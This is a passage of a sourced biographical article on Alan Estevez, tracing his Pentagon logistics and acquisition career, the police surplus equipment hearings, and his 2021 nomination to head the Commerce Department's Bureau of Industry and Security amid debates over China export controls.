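# Alan Estevez: from Pentagon logistics and acquisition to head of US export controls

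## Who is Alan Estevez, and how did he rise through military logistics?

Alan F. Estevez is a former US official who led the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of sensitive technology, from April 2022 to January 2025. Before that he spent 36 years as a civilian in the Defense Department, mostly in logistics, the work of storing, moving and repairing what armed forces use. According to *Alan Estevez*, a National Academy of Public Administration member profile, he left the Pentagon in 2017 and worked for the consulting firm Deloitte until 2022.

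Estevez spent his first 30 years at the Pentagon as a career official, a civil servant who stays on when the president changes. He then held three top posts that require nomination by the president and confirmation by the Senate, two at the Pentagon and one at the Commerce Department. Both Pentagon posts were in the office for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics (AT&L), which at the time oversaw weapons buying, research and supply. As its deputy chief from 2013, he also dealt with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risks.

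The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates goods and technology leaving the United States. To send a controlled item to a given foreign buyer, a company needs an export license, which is government permission for that transaction. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that companies need a license to export to, and it often refuses those licenses.

### The docks and the lost containers

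Estevez graduated from Rutgers University in 1979 with a degree in political science and started work two years later at the Military Ocean Terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, he told DC Velocity, a logistics trade magazine, in 2010. The terminal belonged to the Military Traffic Management Command, which arranged the shipping of military cargo. He held numerous jobs in the command through 1990, in Bayonne, in Oakland, California, and in Falls Church, Virginia, according to his official Defense Logistics Agency biography.

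He then joined the US Army Strategic Logistics Agency, where he managed the Army's program to fix the supply failures of Desert Shield and Desert Storm, the build-up and war against Iraq in 1990 and 1991. The military had shipped 40,000 containers to the Gulf and could not reliably track them. More than half went unused, including containers holding $2.7 billion worth of spare parts, according to the Service to America Medals' *Alan Estevez*, a page on an award he won in 2005. The Army estimated that an effective way to track cargo would have saved it $2 billion. Poor tracking also leads to duplicate orders, since a unit that cannot find its part will order another, which takes up space on the next ship.

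Estevez moved from the Army agency to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's central civilian staff, where he worked on redesigning the department's transport processes. In 1995 he completed a master's degree at the Industrial College of the Armed Forces, where he studied resource strategy for national security.

### Radio tags and the 2005 medal

In October 2002 Estevez entered the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the career civil service, and took charge of supply chain integration for the whole department. His main project there was radio frequency identification (RFID), which he had worked with since the early to mid-1990s.

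An antenna sends out a radio wave, and a tag on a box or pallet returns an identification number, which a database matches to the contents. A bar code scanner needs a clear view of each label. Estevez explained in DVIDS's *New Supply-Tracking System Gets Items to Troops Faster* (2005), a military news story, that a tag works from 15 to 30 feet away and from the bottom of a stack, so a forklift driver can carry a loaded pallet past a reader and get a full list of its contents.

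The Defense Department issued its RFID policy on October 2, 2003, according to MHL News' *DoD Official Wins Percival Award*, a report on an industry prize Estevez received for 2004. Estevez had to get the armed services and some 60,000 suppliers to attach RFID tags. He borrowed openly from Wal-Mart, which was demanding the same of its top suppliers. He began with depots in Pennsylvania and California, planned to add 32 more by January 2006, and set January 2007 as the deadline for full compliance.

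*Supply Master*, Government Executive's 2005 profile of Estevez, opens with an example of why the military's supply problems were urgent. Agents of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, paid an internet liquidator $483 for 42 pairs of new cold-weather boots that the Pentagon had bought for $5,670 and written off as junk. Soon afterward the Defense Logistics Agency, the Pentagon's central supply buyer, ordered 31,420 new pairs of the same model. GAO found that the military had declared $3.5 billion worth of new or barely used goods surplus from 2002 through 2004 and had spent at least $400 million replacing them.

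Estevez received the 2005 Service to America Medal, which the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service awards to federal employees, for building this system of rules requiring suppliers to tag their shipments and a worldwide network of readers that tracked cargo in transit. The award page credits him with marked gains in efficiency and significant savings. Estevez himself was more cautious in October 2005, when nobody had yet measured the returns. He told DVIDS that the department might save between $70 million and $1.7 billion over five years, and he expected the larger benefit to be readiness, with fewer aircraft idle for lack of a part.

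GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2011), an audit of supply to Afghanistan, gave some evidence six years later of how well it worked. Pentagon officials there told the auditors that about 40 percent of the tags on cargo bound for one base carried wrong or incomplete data. This is an estimate for a single base, but it points to a problem that better radios cannot fix, because a tag holds only the data someone has entered. GAO asked for new procedures to ensure that units entered the contents properly. The Pentagon declined in a reply that Estevez signed, saying that adequate rules already existed, including an AT&L memorandum issued in July 2004, when he was in charge of supply chain integration. GAO answered that the rules were clear and that the problem was getting people to follow them.

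### The first career official in the post

Estevez became principal deputy to the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Logistics and Materiel Readiness in November 2006. He served as acting Assistant Secretary from April 2009, which made him the Pentagon's senior logistics official for more than two years before the Senate voted on his nomination.

Estevez told DC Velocity in 2010 that the department had spent about $190 billion on logistics in fiscal year 2009. A later Department of Defense biography gives the budget as over $170 billion. He said the department managed more than 5 million line items, the separate part numbers in its catalog, and ran 19 government maintenance facilities and 25 supply depots. As a private company, it would have ranked among the ten largest in the United States. Estevez directly ordered very little of this work. The US Transportation Command, which runs military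 transport worldwide, and the Defense Logistics Agency carried out most of the joint work, and the armed services supplied their own forces. Commercial carriers moved about half of the air cargo and 80 to 85 percent of the sea cargo. Estevez's office wrote the policy and checked the results, so his influence depended on getting commands and companies to cooperate.

President Obama chose Estevez for the permanent post in March 2011, and he took office on August 8, six days after the Senate confirmed him. He was the first career official to hold the job, which had historically gone to someone from the private sector, according to DC Velocity. The usual argument for hiring an outsider is that they bring fresh commercial practices. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Questions for Alan F. Estevez* (2011), Estevez argued that he was qualified because he had served in every leadership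 position in the logistics office and had also studied commercial methods.

At Estevez's confirmation hearing in July 2011, Senator John McCain asked him what big retailers did that the Pentagon did not, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Consider the Nominations of Madelyn R. Creedon* (2011). Estevez said that retailers worked with their suppliers on demand forecasts much better than the department did, made more use of outside logistics firms, and could shape demand by holding sales. McCain replied that troops in Kabul, Baghdad and Kandahar still told him of long delays whenever they used up supplies faster than planned. Estevez conceded that the department needed to predict better.

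Estevez had been one of the officials whom an appointee from industry could have blamed for such delays, so his appointment put continuity ahead of a fresh look. The committee did not seem to mind. Its chairman, Carl Levin, praised Estevez's rise through the ranks under five administrations, and senators of both parties wished him a quick confirmation.

In a brief exchange at the hearing, Senator Mark Begich of Alaska raised dependence on China for rare earths, saying China had 95 percent or more of capacity. Estevez said that a colleague led on the subject, but that he oversaw the Defense Logistics Agency's stockpile and shared the concern.

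### Supplying Afghanistan, and getting out

Afghanistan was the hardest test of the logistics system Estevez oversaw. The country has no coast, and in 2010 it had only a few major roads; Estevez compared the rest to yak paths. Iran, to the west, was closed to American cargo, which left the countries to the north and Pakistan, where the routes were at risk even before trucks reached the Afghan border.

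The northern routes opened in May 2009. One ran from the Baltic ports of Riga and Tallinn through Russia, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. The other started at Poti in Georgia and went through Azerbaijan to avoid Russia. Both used contracted ships, trains and trucks, according to GAO, and they carried only nonlethal goods such as construction material. Ammunition and weapons had to go through Pakistan or by air.

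Fuel and water were the main burden inside the country and, by Levin's figure, filled 80 percent of ground convoys. Each convoy was a target for roadside bombs. Estevez told the senators he would cut demand by writing fuel-efficient generators and housing into the contracts for running bases, and that more airdrops to remote outposts would take trucks off the road.

The pressure peaked with the troop surge in Afghanistan. In December 2009 the president ordered 30,000 more troops there by the following August, on top of about 20,000 sent earlier that year. In *Assistant Secretary of Defense (L&MR) Alan F. Estevez*, a 2012 interview in the Pentagon's acquisition magazine, Defense AT&L, Estevez recalled that the Transportation Command had said no more equipment would fit into the schedule if the troops were to arrive on time. The department then fitted in more than 7,000 armored all-terrain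 vehicles built to survive mines and ambushes.

The audit partly explains how this was done. Flying some 4,000 of these vehicles straight to Afghanistan would have cost about $700 million. Sending them by sea was cheaper but exposed them to theft, damage and border delays on the final stretch by road. The department instead shipped them part of the way and flew them the rest, which saved about $300 million compared with direct flights and freed scarce aircraft for other loads. On this point, GAO's findings support Estevez's account of a flexible system.

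The same audit is much more critical of routine deliveries. The Pentagon's standard required 85 percent of supplies sent by surface to arrive within 97 days of the order. From December 2009 through March 2011, surface shipments never met that standard, and commercial air shipments from the United States met theirs six times. Among surface shipments of supplies due from 2008 through 2010, 19 percent had no recorded delivery date, and 63 percent of those with complete records came late, most of them by more than a week.

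Estevez signed the department's reply, which GAO printed, on September 8, 2011, a month after he took office. He admitted the missed standards and pointed out that the audit had coincided with the surge. Over the same period, he wrote, forces in Afghanistan had raised food stocks from 30 days' supply to more than 60 and fuel stocks from 30 days to 45. He said this showed "a robust supply network, not hampered by delivery timelines".

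The figures on stocks are a fair defense against any suggestion that troops were close to running out, but they are less relevant to delays in spare parts. Planners can order food and fuel in bulk months ahead, while a mechanic with a grounded helicopter needs one particular item. The department also rejected GAO's request that the Transportation Command track deliveries all the way to combat outposts, because it read its own doctrine as making commanders in the field responsible for the last leg. As a result, no single body could see whether an order had reached the soldier who placed it. Several commands shared responsibility for the delays, and GAO had rated Pentagon supply chain management a high-risk area since 1990, long before Estevez had any say in it.

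By early 2012 Estevez also had to deal with Pakistan's closure of its routes to American cargo in both directions, just as the department was starting to plan the withdrawal. In 2011 he had told the Senate that planners were shifting cargo to the north and had prepared alternatives that used only aircraft. In 2012 he reported that food and fuel stocks were rising again despite the closure.

Estevez expected getting equipment out of Afghanistan to be much tougher than the withdrawal from Iraq. When US forces left Iraq, trucks drove south to Kuwait, which had good ports, American camps and logistics troops to wash and prepare vehicles before loading them onto ships. Estevez called Kuwait a "catcher's mitt", and Afghanistan had nothing like it. The northern routes, which crossed several Central Asian borders, Russia and the Baltic states, had worked well for bringing supplies in, but the military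 had barely tried using them to take equipment out. The fighting was also still going on. He gave no date for finishing the job, but he expected Pakistan to reopen its routes at some point, which it did in July 2012.

### The priorities of 2012

In the Defense AT&L interview, Estevez set out four priorities. The first was sustaining the war and managing the withdrawal. The other three were managing battlefield contractors, planning for the upkeep of weapons over their whole life, and running the supply chain better.

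Outside evidence casts the most doubt on Estevez's claim about contractors, who kept bases running, repaired equipment and managed supplies. In 2010 he said the military could not do without them. In 2012 he said the department had done a great job of turning its contracting around over the previous five years. It had closed a "gaping wound", he said, and now had to make the lessons part of its culture before the next war.

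The Commission on Wartime Contracting, a bipartisan panel chartered by Congress, had estimated that waste and fraud in Iraq and Afghanistan cost at least $31 billion, according to its *Wartime Contracting Commission releases final report to Congress* (2011). Its upper estimate was $60 billion, Federal News Network reported. These estimates include other agencies, such as the State Department, and the earlier years of both wars, so they cannot show whether the Pentagon improved in the later years. A statement by Dov Zakheim, a commission member and former Pentagon comptroller, is more relevant to that question. He told senators in 2011 that after a decade of war the government still could not ensure good value for its contract dollars, as quoted in the National Law Review's *Sending Troops Home Could Pave Way for More Non-Competitive Defense Contracting*.

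Planning for contractor support also had gaps. GAO had found only four war plans with an approved annex on the subject, and those annexes mostly repeated general guidance. When the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Estevez about this in 2011, he promised specialist planners for each regional command and said the department expected to add more than 50 others across the services and agencies. The remedy was sensible but still mostly a plan. His remark in the interview that there was "still some work to be done" fits the record better than the praise that came before it.

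Estevez's argument about upkeep reached furthest beyond logistics, because he wanted logisticians involved when the department settled a weapon's design. He said that research, development and purchase make up about 30 percent of a weapon's lifetime cost, and keeping it working for 30 to 50 years makes up the other 70. He gave this split as a general tendency and did not break it down by type of weapon. If a program costs $3 billion to develop and buy and $7 billion to sustain, a design change that adds $300 million to the first figure pays for itself by cutting upkeep by a little over 4 percent. Yet budget debates at the time of purchase tend to focus on the $3 billion. Estevez said that the boards that approve major programs now gave sustainment a higher priority. At the 2011 hearing, McCain had said that operating and sustaining the F-35 fighter might cost more than $1 trillion over its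 life.

One of his tools was the performance-based contract, under which the department pays a company to keep equipment ready for use instead of paying for each part and repair. He thought a good one could save money or raise readiness, sometimes both, but required the department's best contracting officers. A study of existing contracts had found problems with some of them.

Estevez could point to $366 million cut from the Defense Department's budget plan through tighter inventory control, which he had described to the Senate as a down payment. A GAO review of a program to speed up distribution found quicker deliveries for some customers in three regional commands, but the Pentagon still often missed its standards. He told the magazine that the department did not "do IT well" and that he wished it would do better.

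By then he had won Presidential Rank Awards, which go to senior career officials, in 2006 and 2010, and two medals for civilian service from the Office of the Secretary of Defense. At the 2011 hearing, Senator Kelly Ayotte had asked him how to fix weapons buying after a decade in which $46 billion went to systems that never reached the troops. He answered that he had a say in buying as the department's logistician, but that it was not his main focus. Buying became a large part of his job in October 2013, when he was promoted to AT&L's principal deputy under secretary.

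## What did he do as the Pentagon's deputy acquisition chief, and then at Deloitte?

Estevez was second in command of the Pentagon's acquisition, technology and logistics office (AT&L) from October 2013 to January 2017, under Frank Kendall, who had held the deputy's post before him. The office was also responsible for testing, military bases, the health of the defense industry, and nuclear, chemical and biological matters, according to the Department of Defense web page *AT&L Leadership*.

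The law firm Covington, which Estevez joined in 2025, says he oversaw more than 40,000 people, a $20 billion budget and $300 billion a year in spending on equipment and services. Those figures are on the scale of the whole organization, which Kendall ran. Estevez (2013) described the job more modestly in *Advance Questions for Alan Estevez*, his written answers to the Senate before his confirmation. He would be Kendall's principal adviser and take on whatever duties Kendall gave him.

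The deputy's post was vacant, but Estevez was already doing much of the work. By February 2013 he had spent a year helping Kendall with the full range of the office's business.

### Thirteen months to confirmation

The White House announced his nomination on September 21, 2012, according to Nextgov's *Alan Estevez nominated for senior DOD procurement job* (2012). President Obama nominated him again in January 2013, and the Senate Armed Services Committee held its hearing on February 28. In March, Senator John Cornyn of Texas placed a hold on the nomination, blocking the faster approval process that requires every senator's consent.

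Cornyn objected to the more than $1 billion in no-bid contracts that the Pentagon had given Rosoboronexport, Russia's state arms exporter, since 2011 for Mi-17 helicopters for the Afghan military. Rosoboronexport was also arming Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria's civil war. Cornyn said he had nothing against Estevez and wanted the department's attention, according to the Congressional Record's *Nomination of Alan F. Estevez* (2013). Carl Levin, the committee's chairman, replied that Estevez had not ordered the helicopters and could not cancel them. On October 30 the Senate voted 91 to 8 to end debate and confirmed Estevez the same day.

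The February hearing had been rougher than his first one in 2011. Roughly half of the department's major weapons programs had exceeded the cost-growth limits that Congress set to identify seriously troubled programs. Estevez still wrote that the department's process for making buying decisions was "sound and efficient" and recommended no changes. He favored better management within the existing system, including caps on program costs.

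In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Consider the Nominations* (2013), Senator John McCain pressed Estevez on two failures. The Air Force had just abandoned a logistics software system after spending about $1 billion and getting less than $150 million of useful hardware and software. Estevez said he believed two earlier managers had lost their positions over it, though he would have to check. McCain then said that Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35 fighter, had earned a 7 percent profit on it since 2001 despite massive overruns. Estevez said he could not answer for the past, but that the department now had a fixed-price contract with incentives and Lockheed would pay to fix faults found in aircraft built before testing was complete. When McCain asked him to promise that the government would not pay for any more overruns, he said he "could not possibly do that".

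Levin pressed Estevez on why the department wrote contracts that did not let it recover money when a contractor failed. Estevez had written that fixed-price contracts were wrong for developing major weapons because they put too much risk on industry. Levin pointed out that Congress had just passed a law encouraging the department to reduce technical risks early so that it could use such contracts, and Estevez agreed to reconsider.

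### Foreign buyers and stolen designs

Estevez also represented the Defense Department on CFIUS. The Treasury Secretary chairs the committee, and the other eight members include the heads of the Defense, State, Commerce and Energy departments, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

Companies usually bring a deal to the committee themselves. In Estevez's time the members had 30 days to look for national security risks and could take another 45 to investigate. They could clear the deal, agree on conditions with the companies, or send it to the president, who had 15 days to decide whether to block it. The Defense Department mainly judges how a sale would affect the armed forces. A foreign buyer might, for example, gain a technology that American weapons depend on or take over a supplier the department cannot easily replace.

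At the time, the committee dealt mainly with takeovers that gave a foreign investor control of an American business. In 2018 Congress extended its powers to some minority stakes in sensitive companies and to land purchases near military bases.

His biographies name no deal that he worked on, and federal law keeps companies' filings with the committee confidential, so it is hard to judge his influence on its decisions. In his 2013 answers, he wrote that foreign investment had mostly helped the United States by bringing in capital and access to advanced technology, but that in the defense sector it could also expose the intellectual property that gave American forces their advantage. Most officials of either party could have agreed with that, so it gives little idea of how he would have decided a difficult case.

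Estevez opposed further mergers among the largest defense contractors because they would reduce competition, but he expected some smaller firms to merge as budgets fell. The department had tested a method for finding a weapons program's most critical and fragile suppliers on the Abrams tank. He supported extending it to other programs, though he noted that the trial had been labor-intensive.

When Senator Joe Donnelly of Indiana asked about China's use of cyberattacks to steal intellectual property, Estevez said that cyber was "not exactly my area". He added that Kendall had asked him to lead a task force on the theft of data from defense contractors, including valuable unclassified information. Levin reminded him that a new law required contractors to report such intrusions, and Estevez said he would carry it out.

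His written answers covered counterfeit electronic parts and suppliers who might sabotage the department's systems. AT&L had issued guidance on counterfeits in March 2012 and was drafting a policy for the whole department. In the defense law for fiscal year 2011, Congress had given the Pentagon new powers over risky suppliers of information technology. Two years later the department had a draft rule and was running exercises to learn how the powers would work.

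The department had moved faster against contractors in Afghanistan who supported insurgents. Under a law for fiscal year 2012, the regional commander could identify such a company, and contracting officers could then cut it off from contract work. By February 2013, the commander had issued four notices, which ended three subcontracts. At the hearing, Senator Kelly Ayotte proposed using the same powers beyond Afghanistan. Estevez welcomed the idea but wanted due diligence for the contractors, because officials could act on classified information.

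### DARPA and the laboratories

AT&L also supervised the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for high-risk research that might produce a large military advantage. Estevez was not closely involved in its daily work. DARPA's director reported to the Assistant Secretary for Research and Engineering, who reported to Kendall. Estevez recommended no change to that arrangement.

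The senators asked whether DARPA was neglecting long-term research in favor of battlefield needs. He thought the agency had the balance about right and had learned lessons from its near-term work that it could apply to its other research. He thought it was harder to get the armed services to adopt DARPA's inventions, because its projects tend to challenge the way the services already do things. He promised to make adoption a high priority.

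Similarly, he said the wars had pushed the department's own laboratories toward quick results, and he expected a modest shift back to longer-term research as the fighting wound down. He would judge the laboratories mainly by the technology they got to the troops, the quality of their staff, and outside reviews. For basic research he suggested counting publications, patents and technologies that reached weapons programs, though he admitted these measures were incomplete. The defense law for fiscal year 2009 let laboratory directors spend up to 3 percent of their funds on innovative projects of their own choosing. They were using 1 to 2 percent, and Estevez was content to let them decide how much to spend.

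These answers are evidence of what he intended before he took office. They show that he knew the system in detail and was broadly satisfied with it.

### Surplus equipment for the police

The best-documented questioning of Estevez came in September 2014 and concerned the 1033 program, through which the Pentagon transfers surplus military equipment to police forces. The program was far from the center of his job. On August 9 a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, had shot dead Michael Brown, an unarmed 18-year-old. Police met the protests that followed with armored vehicles, tear gas and assault rifles, which drew attention to the program.

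Congress had first authorized the transfers in its defense law for fiscal year 1991. Estevez (2014), in *Oversight of Federal Programs for Equipping State and Local Law Enforcement Agencies*, explained the process to the Senate Homeland Security Committee. Once no part of the military wanted an item, a police department could ask for it through a coordinator whom the state's governor had appointed. The coordinator screened the request and passed it to the Defense Logistics Agency, which checked it against the size of the police force. The coordinators and the agency together turned down about a quarter of requests. The police paid for transport, upkeep and training.

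The program had handed over equipment that originally cost more than $5.1 billion since 1990. Estevez told the committee that about 96 percent of it was ordinary property, such as office furniture, blankets and tool kits, and 4 percent was military equipment. That split appears to count items, since 78,000 of the 1.9 million pieces transferred in the previous year were military. It is a weak guide to how heavily armed the police had become, because a blanket counts as much as an armored truck. At the time, police forces held about 460,000 pieces of military equipment, of which 92,442, or one in five, were small arms. They also had 617 mine-resistant trucks (MRAPs) and 616 aircraft.

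Estevez's figures for Ferguson were a stronger defense. The city's police had received two Humvees, a generator and a cargo trailer. Other departments in St. Louis County had received 12 rifles, 6 pistols, 3 helicopters, 7 more Humvees and some smaller items, but no MRAPs. By those numbers, the program could have supplied only a small part of the equipment seen on television. NPR's David Welna reported that the Department of Homeland Security had separately given local police $41 billion in grants over 12 years.

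Senator Claire McCaskill of Missouri, who had called for the hearing, said Washington was pushing military equipment on local police wholesale. Estevez answered that the Defense Department "does not push equipment on any police force". In a narrow sense he was right, since police departments got equipment only if they requested it. But McCaskill had found requests that the agency should have refused by its own standard. Estevez had said a force of 10 officers would not get 20 rifles. The police department of Lake Angelus, Michigan, had one full-time officer and had received 13 military assault weapons since 2011. Thirteen departments with fewer than 10 full-time officers had received MRAPs.

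Police in Texas had 73 MRAPs while the state's National Guard had six, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ferguson fallout*. Estevez said that the police got the older ones, and that "an MRAP is a truck", not an offensive weapon. In 2013, he had listed his part in buying and fielding the vehicles among his qualifications. McCaskill also asked why the department was buying things it did not use, a question similar to GAO's complaint about the discarded boots nine years earlier.

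Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky asked what use police had for the 12,000 bayonets they had received, a figure from an NPR investigation. Estevez said he could not answer that, and Paul replied that the answer was "none". Paul also objected more broadly that the country had long kept soldiers out of policing, and that giving police the army's equipment blurred the line. In the PBS report *Post Ferguson, senators question military-to-police weapons programs*, Bowman (2014) judged that Estevez and the other officials often evaded pointed questions.

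Estevez was fairly candid about the bayonets, but the position he had to defend was flawed. He told the senators that the Pentagon had no expertise in policing and could not assess how a police department used its equipment. That is a fair reason to leave the decision to local police, but it is also a reason for a military agency not to hand out rifles with so few checks. The Pentagon did enforce its record-keeping rules. In fiscal year 2013 it temporarily suspended 21 states from the program for losing track of equipment or managing it badly, but those suspensions did not address whether the police needed the equipment.

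By November the department had made some concessions. In a joint statement to a House subcommittee, Estevez and the admiral who ran the Defense Logistics Agency announced that police would have to submit a training plan with any request for armored vehicles (Estevez and Harnitchek, 2014, *Oversight of Federal Programs for Equipping State and Local Law Enforcement Agencies*). In September, when McCaskill complained that there was no training requirement, Estevez had replied only that the Pentagon could not train police. The department would also consult the Justice and Homeland Security departments more and tell them when it suspended a police force, so that they could consider this when awarding grants. Estevez and Harnitchek acknowledged that the program did nothing for the Pentagon's own mission, but called the transfers a good use of taxpayers' money.

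President Obama went further in January 2015, when he issued an executive order creating a group of federal agencies to review all such programs. That May the group barred police from receiving bayonets through the programs. MRAPs remained available, but departments had to justify their requests and train their officers. President Trump revoked the order in August 2017, seven months after Estevez left the Pentagon.

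### Deloitte

Estevez joined Deloitte's consulting business in June 2017 as a national security strategy and logistics executive. He helped clients improve how they bought goods, managed contracts and ran their supply chains, according to *Honorable Alan Estevez*, a 2020 conference biography from the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group. The biography does not name the clients. Covington adds that he led buying, contracting and logistics support for several complex operations, which it does not name.

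He stayed involved in the debate over foreign investment. In December 2017, he testified to a House subcommittee about the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) as Congress considered changing the committee's powers. He said that his views were his own and that his expertise came from his Pentagon post (Estevez, 2017, *Examining the Operations of the Committee on Foreign Investment*).

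When he returned to government in 2022, his consulting work came under federal ethics rules. A nominee must disclose his finances and sign an agreement on how he will handle conflicts of interest, including those involving former employers and clients. The Office of Government Ethics reviews both documents and reports to the Senate committee, according to *An overview of Biden's cabinet members' handling of financial conflicts of interest*, a guide from the Washington watchdog group CREW. The financial disclosure matters most for a consultant entering a regulatory agency, because it asks nominees to name clients whose work brought in more than $5,000 in a year. It is therefore a better source than his biographies for any companies he had advised and would later regulate.

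## Why was he chosen to run export controls, and why did confirmation take more than eight months?

President Biden named Estevez as his nominee for Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security, the head of BIS, on July 13, 2021, in the White House's *President Biden Announces 11 Key Nominations* (2021). The nomination reached the Senate two days later, according to the White House's *Administration of Joseph R. Biden, Jr., 2021* (2021). The post had been vacant since Mira Ricardel resigned under President Trump, and Jeremy Pelter was running BIS as acting under secretary.

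During the Trump administration, the bureau had gone from obscurity to the center of US technology policy toward China. The administration added hundreds of Chinese companies to the Entity List, including Huawei, the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment, which it added in 2019. In 2018 Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which gives BIS its main powers. The act required BIS to identify and control emerging technologies, which are still developing, and foundational ones, which companies already produce.

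BIS had used its new powers unevenly. In *The Agency at the Center of America's Tech Fight With China*, Swanson (2021) reported for The New York Times that officials wrote many of the restrictions haphazardly and that these often did less than intended. Trump also eased some of them to advance a trade deal. He gave the telecommunications company ZTE a reprieve, and his administration licensed sales to Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC.

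By early 2021 lawmakers and lobbyists were fighting over who should lead the bureau. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Swanson that BIS officials had spent 30 years learning that exports were good for America and so resisted tighter controls. Chip companies feared that controls would be too tight. John Neuffer, who led their trade association, said that China provided about a third of the industry's revenue, which helped pay for the research that kept American firms ahead. If a Chinese buyer can get something as good elsewhere, a ban costs the American seller money and denies China little.

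### The safe choice

Many people in the field considered Kevin Wolf the best-qualified candidate, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2021). As an assistant secretary of commerce under President Obama, Wolf had led the bureau's 2016 action against ZTE. He then joined a law firm and advised American companies on getting licenses to sell to Chinese firms such as Huawei. China hawks held that work against him, but Wolf said he had only helped companies understand the new rules, as other export lawyers did.

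Some who wanted to remake the bureau backed James Mulvenon, an expert on the Chinese military. He had called for BIS to put national security ahead of the interests "of Silicon Valley, Wall Street and other multinationals". Wolf and Mulvenon were the other top candidates, according to The Hill's *Former Pentagon official selected to oversee export control at Commerce Dept*, which cited The Wall Street Journal.

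Choosing either man would have looked like a victory for one camp. Estevez had represented the Pentagon on CFIUS but had said little in public about exports to China, so opponents had little to attack. Reuters suggested that this might help him in a Senate where China hawks had attacked other Biden nominees. That explanation is plausible, but it comes from outside observers, while an administration official cited his decades of experience in national security.

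Before the Senate confirmed Gina Raimondo as Secretary of Commerce, the office of Republican Representative Fitzgerald urged senators in a memo to wait until she promised a BIS chief with national security credentials and expertise on the Chinese Communist Party. Estevez clearly had the credentials, but his expertise on China was harder to show. Two former heads of BIS gave him measured support. Eric Hirschhorn called him "a very solid guy", and William Reinsch said he was "fine" but that the White House should be embarrassed for not choosing Wolf.

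### The hearing and the written answers

At his hearing on September 21, Estevez told the Senate Banking Committee that at the Pentagon he had to provide American forces with the best weapons in the world, while at BIS he would have to keep adversaries from getting American technology that could harm national security (Estevez 2021, *Opening Statement of Alan Estevez*).

Both jobs protect the same military lead, but buying weapons brings American companies revenue, while refusing export licenses can make them lose sales. At the same hearing, Pat Toomey of Pennsylvania, the committee's senior Republican, said in his *Opening Statement* (2021) that BIS could reshape the supply chains of entire industries and had to protect security without unduly harming American companies.

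Huawei had become a test for Biden's nominees. Raimondo had drawn Republican criticism in January for declining to promise that the company would stay on the Entity List. Estevez called Huawei a national security threat and said he expected it to remain listed unless "things change", Reuters reported. He promised only to "look at" Honor, a phone maker that Huawei had spun off, to see whether Huawei was using it to get around the restrictions.

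Toomey then asked in writing what would have to change before BIS considered removing Huawei. Estevez replied that he saw no reason to remove the company and noted that Congress had set extra conditions for doing so, but he named none of his own, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Questions for Mr. Alan F. Estevez* (2021).

He also explained that companies could still apply for licenses to sell to Huawei despite the listing. The Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments reviewed every application. They considered items case by case if the items could support only networks older than 5G, and applied a presumption of denial to everything else. When Toomey asked what would make him more or less likely to approve a license, he only described this existing policy.

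Estevez said more about working with allies. He agreed with ECRA's statement that controls work best when many countries apply them. If the established international groups could not agree, he wanted BIS to work with a smaller set of like-minded countries and hold direct talks with those that supplied the technologies of concern. He thought the United States should act alone only to protect important security or foreign policy interests, and only when it could not get effective joint controls. Toomey had warned that strict American rules had helped foreign competitors grow in machine tools, commercial space and thermal imaging.

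Estevez gave no timetable or threshold for when BIS should stop waiting for allies and act alone.

Estevez promised to make work on emerging and foundational technologies a priority and to follow the tests in ECRA, which required BIS to consider how far other countries had developed a technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether they would limit its spread. Toomey pointed out that in three years the bureau's only step on foundational technologies had been to ask for public comment, in August 2020. Estevez said he had not worked at the bureau and lacked the information to judge its progress. He added that foreign companies often already made such products, so new controls needed careful calibration.

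Estevez said yes when Toomey asked whether he would consult industry and give companies time to comment on new rules. He avoided giving a yes or no answer when asked whether he would respond to all of Toomey's requests for information, send Congress classified quarterly summaries of control decisions, or support removing the tariffs on steel and aluminum. Commerce staff and other agencies helped him draft his answers, so the answers reflect the administration's caution as well as his own.

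### Cotton's hold and the foreign direct product rule

The committee sent the nomination to the full Senate on October 5, according to the U.S. Senate's *Executive Calendar* (2022). Robert Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat, had opposed it in committee. On October 14, Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, placed a hold on it.

Cotton's hold, like the one on Estevez in 2013, prevented a quick confirmation but did not defeat the nomination. To get around a hold, the majority leader must use hours or days of floor time to force a recorded vote rather than hold a quick voice vote, according to The Hill's *Hawley lifts hold on Biden's pick for NATO envoy, teeing up confirmation*. With dozens of nominations waiting, the leader has good reason to let the administration bargain with the senator instead.

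An aide told Alper and Freifeld (2021, *Senator Cotton delays vote on Biden's pick for powerful China job*) that Cotton had not had a chance to question Estevez. Cotton and Bill Hagerty of Tennessee, who had questioned Estevez at the hearing, now sent him a letter with eight sets of questions. They told him to begin his reply with "Yes" or "No" wherever they asked for a commitment.

The senators wanted tighter limits on selling China the tools to design and make chips, according to *Cotton, Hagerty Demand that Estevez Confirm Chinese Communist Party Threat* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2021). They named electronic design automation, which is software for laying out chips, and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light to print very fine circuit patterns. They also asked whether Honor belonged on the Entity List and whether BIS's security infrastructure, including its classified networks,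 matched that of other national security agencies.

Their most far-reaching request concerned the foreign direct product rule. This rule extends export controls, which ordinarily cover goods leaving the United States, to certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. In August 2020 BIS widened the version that applied to Huawei. A foreign company could then need a license to supply Huawei if it made the item directly from certain US technology or software, or with factory equipment that was itself a product of such technology.

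Under a US export rule, a chip factory in Asia that used a machine built with American technology might need US government permission to sell its chips to Huawei, even if neither the chips nor the machine had ever been in the United States. Cotton and Hagerty asked Estevez to review whether to extend the rule to Chinese companies on the Entity List that had ties to the military or to human rights abuses.

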